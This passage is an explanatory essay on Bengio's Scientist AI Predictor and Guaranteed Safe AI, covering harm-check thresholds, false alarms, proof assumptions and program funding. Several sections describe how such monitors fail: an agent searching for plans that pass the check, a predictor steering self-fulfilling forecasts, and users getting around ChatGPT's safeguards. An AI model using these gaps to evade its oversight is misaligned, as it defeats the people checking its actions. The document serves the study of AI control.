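*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed the design further and called its question-answering part the Predictor. The training data would record most text as a claim, such as "Author A wrote X", and the Predictor would have to estimate separately the probability that X is true. People could then ask whether X is true, not just what someone would say about it. This is one approach to the problem of the fooled camera, but the researchers accept that it is only a partial solution, because the Predictor might contain information that it can't put into words.

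The Predictor would learn from a fixed dataset, and training would never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. Training on human approval, by contrast, favours answers that have a certain effect on people.

### When to block an action

To check another agent's action, the 2025 version of Scientist AI would list the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the chance that the action violates at least one of them, and block the action if that chance exceeded a threshold. Suppose the rule is "don't damage anything", and a delivery robot is about to push a chair aside, with a 40% chance of scratching the floor. If a scratch counts as damage under at least one plausible reading, the estimate is 40%, and Scientist AI would block the push if the threshold were lower than that.

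The 2026 version compares acting with a safe default, such as waiting. If $Q(H)$ is the Predictor's estimate of the probability of a harm $H$, the check computes

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{Q(H\mid\text{act})}{1-Q(H\mid\text{act})}-\ln\frac{Q(H\mid\text{wait})}{1-Q(H\mid\text{wait})}$$

and blocks the action if $\Delta$ is at least $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 1, it blocks anything that multiplies the odds of harm by 2.7 or more.

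| Proposed action | Chance of harm if the robot acts | Chance of harm if it waits | $\Delta$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive around the vase | 2% | 1% | 0.7 | Allow |
| Drive through the vase | 90% | 1% | 6.8 | Block |
| Cross a crowded room | 35% | 20% | 0.8 | Allow |
| Use a rarely faulty lift | 0.03% | 0.01% | 1.1 | Block |

The rule blocks the lift, which adds 0.02 percentage points of risk, but allows the crowded room, which adds 15. Designers who care about total harm would also need a limit on the probability itself.

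Small risks can also add up. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the check allows 50 actions that each raise $\Delta$ by just under that amount, the odds of harm could grow almost 150-fold, which would raise a 0.1% chance to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole period of use, and say designers must separately check that the rule for single actions keeps the system within it.

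A low threshold causes false alarms. *AI Safety* (2026) would combine the Predictor with other, partly independent controls. It gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 patches a year and the Predictor's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, so that 20% of the patches it gives a 20% probability of harm are harmful.

| Estimated chance of harm | Patches | Harmful | Harmless |
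|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 0.9 | 8,999.1 |
| 0.5% | 900 | 4.5 | 895.5 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 80 |

A threshold of 1% blocks the 100 riskiest patches, 80 of which are harmless, and lets through 5.4 harmful ones on average. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% stops another 4.5 harmful patches but also blocks 895.5 more harmless ones, or 199 for each extra harmful patch stopped. The lower threshold is therefore worthwhile only if letting through a harmful patch is more than 199 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If a person spends ten minutes reviewing each blocked patch, it also raises the yearly workload from 17 hours to 167.

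A real Predictor's estimates would be less reliable than this. Bengio and colleagues suggest putting a confidence interval around each estimate and using a stricter threshold when the interval is wide, which would cause even more false alarms.

### Could training produce a dangerous predictor anyway?

A Predictor could underestimate harm systematically even though nothing rewarded it for doing so. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the check in place, raises the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit. Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces one:

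$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\,R.$$

Suppose untrained Predictors are grouped by training error. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors in a group. If $R$ were 1 in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most 1 in a million.

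They expect $R$ to be tiny for harms that require many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the Predictor checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot. The chatbot could seriously harm 100 users over 100 critical messages each only if the Predictor misjudged all 10,000 messages in the same direction. If 1% of Predictors make each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$.

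The researchers offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the share could be much larger. A Predictor that doesn't recognize steady flattery as harmful might misjudge all 10,000 messages for that reason alone, and close to 1% of Predictors could have this blind spot. Nobody can calculate $R$ or $C$ directly for a real system. Testers could show that $R$ is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find them would not prove that $R$ is small.

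### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing can't provide enough confidence in powerful systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper's alternative, which Bengio supports, has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

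For example, suppose designers want to prove that a delivery robot will never hit a vase that stands in its path. Their world model contains these assumptions:

- The robot moves at no more than 1 metre per second.
- Its brakes slow it by at least 1 metre per second every second.
- Its distance sensor is wrong by at most 5 centimetres.
- The vase doesn't move.

The robot starts more than 70 centimetres away, measures the distance ten times a second, and brakes when the reading falls below 70 centimetres. At the last reading before it brakes, the vase is at least 65 centimetres away. The robot can travel up to 10 centimetres before the next reading and needs at most 50 more to stop, so it always stops at least 5 centimetres short. The proof covers every speed and sensor error that the assumptions allow, including combinations that nobody has tested. It also holds no matter which software chooses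 the route, as long as that software can't override the brakes.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept three levels of rigour:

- **A proof** that the system always meets the specification, as in this example.
- **A sound upper bound** on the probability of a violation. If the brakes fail in at most 1 in 100,000 stops, nothing else can cause a collision, and the robot stops at most 50 times a day, the chance of a collision is at most 1 in 2,000 per day.
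- **An estimate of such a bound** that approaches the correct value as computing power increases. At any given moment, the estimate may still be too low. Scientist AI aims for a guarantee of this kind.

### A proof about the wrong world

If someone mops the hallway and the brakes become half as effective, one of the proof's assumptions is no longer true. The robot then needs a full metre to stop and hits the vase, even though the proof is still valid.

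Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the world model should cover every future effect that matters for safety, and overestimate the danger where it can't be exact. Designers could assume wet floors everywhere and make the robot brake at 1.2 metres, but it might then be unable to pass a vase in a narrow hallway. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann also proposes monitoring whether new observations fit the world model. Some designs would add a backup controller. A monitor could detect a wet floor when the robot first brakes on it, but that would be too late if the first stop is in front of the vase.

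The theorem about the Predictor has a similar limit. It measures danger by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data, not by what is true. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is toxic, even a perfect Predictor would let an agent release it.

### Who defines harm?

The hallway proof only requires measuring a distance, but there is no comparable measure for "don't manipulate the owner". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once or learning them.

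Bengio and colleagues would describe the harm in ordinary language, so they don't have to find it among a latent state's unlabelled numbers. They still have to assume that the Predictor understands the description as people do. They also concede that a definition of harm that could withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that their definition doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the check and not the Predictor's training.

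That is a good reason to think the Predictor won't learn to exploit the definition, but it doesn't apply to the agent whose actions the Predictor checks. If that agent is a planner that keeps proposing plans until one passes, it is searching for harms that the definition leaves out or the Predictor underestimates.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A forecast can change what it predicts. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. If the Predictor announces a chance of "up" between 25% and 75%, that becomes the real chance. The Predictor could therefore steer the number towards 10 by announcing 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above, and all its forecasts would be correct.

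The 2025 proposal avoids this by asking the Predictor what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. A second copy then estimates whether revealing the answer would do harm. In the 2026 design, the Predictor estimates what would follow each possible announcement, and separate code chooses among the announcements that would come true. That code must follow written rules that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that the problem of having several correct answers then arises in this code instead of the Predictor.

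The researchers also want training not to favour one future over another when both are equally likely in advance. In the example, a Predictor that favours neither has to treat positive and negative numbers as mirror images. It can't steer towards 10, because pushing the number up from 5 would mean pushing it down from −5. But it could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The researchers require this symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly make uneven errors.

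### Turning a predictor into an agent

A short program could turn the Predictor into an agent. The program would list 1,000 possible actions, query the Predictor for the probability that each would achieve the user's goal, carry out the best one, add the result to its next query, and repeat. The combined system would be an explicit planner with the user's goal as its objective. Users have reason to build it because a system that acts saves them work, which is also why they turned tool AI into agents.

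Bengio and colleagues expect people to try this and propose technical guardrails, security around access to the system, and laws. They also suggest that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its own checks attached, could be a good starting point for safer agents. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, questions designed to fool the Predictor, or agents built on top of it.

### What exists by late 2026

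Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero has since received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale.

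LawZero does not appear to have published measurements of a trained Predictor. The 2026 paper contains definitions, proofs and informal arguments, but no experiments. It lists requirements for sorting raw text into facts and claims but does not give a finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues also have not yet tested whether the Predictor would interpret factual questions correctly in fields where its data contain only people's claims. The robot safety filters are closer to a working harm check, but each covers only a narrow task.

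Guaranteed Safe AI has a stronger practical basis, at least for software. Engineers have already proved some components correct, such as seL4, the core of an operating system. According to Ammann, such components withstood sustained attacks by testers in an American programme that used real systems, including a manned helicopter. Proving correctness takes a lot of work, which has historically grown quickly with the size of the system. AI could do much of this work without people having to trust the AI, because a small, trusted program can check a finished proof.

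The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, under Dalrymple. ARIA hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety. In late 2025 it dropped a planned £18 million machine-learning project because it expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary capabilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). It moved the money to tools for writing and checking mathematical models.

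By May 2026 Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple, thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. The programme now concentrates on verified software, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove widely used software and hardware correct, including software for containing AI agents. The programme ends in 2027, and ARIA hopes to move on to systems such as power grids and medical devices. A gatekeeper that could verify a general-purpose agent's effects on people has been proposed but not built.
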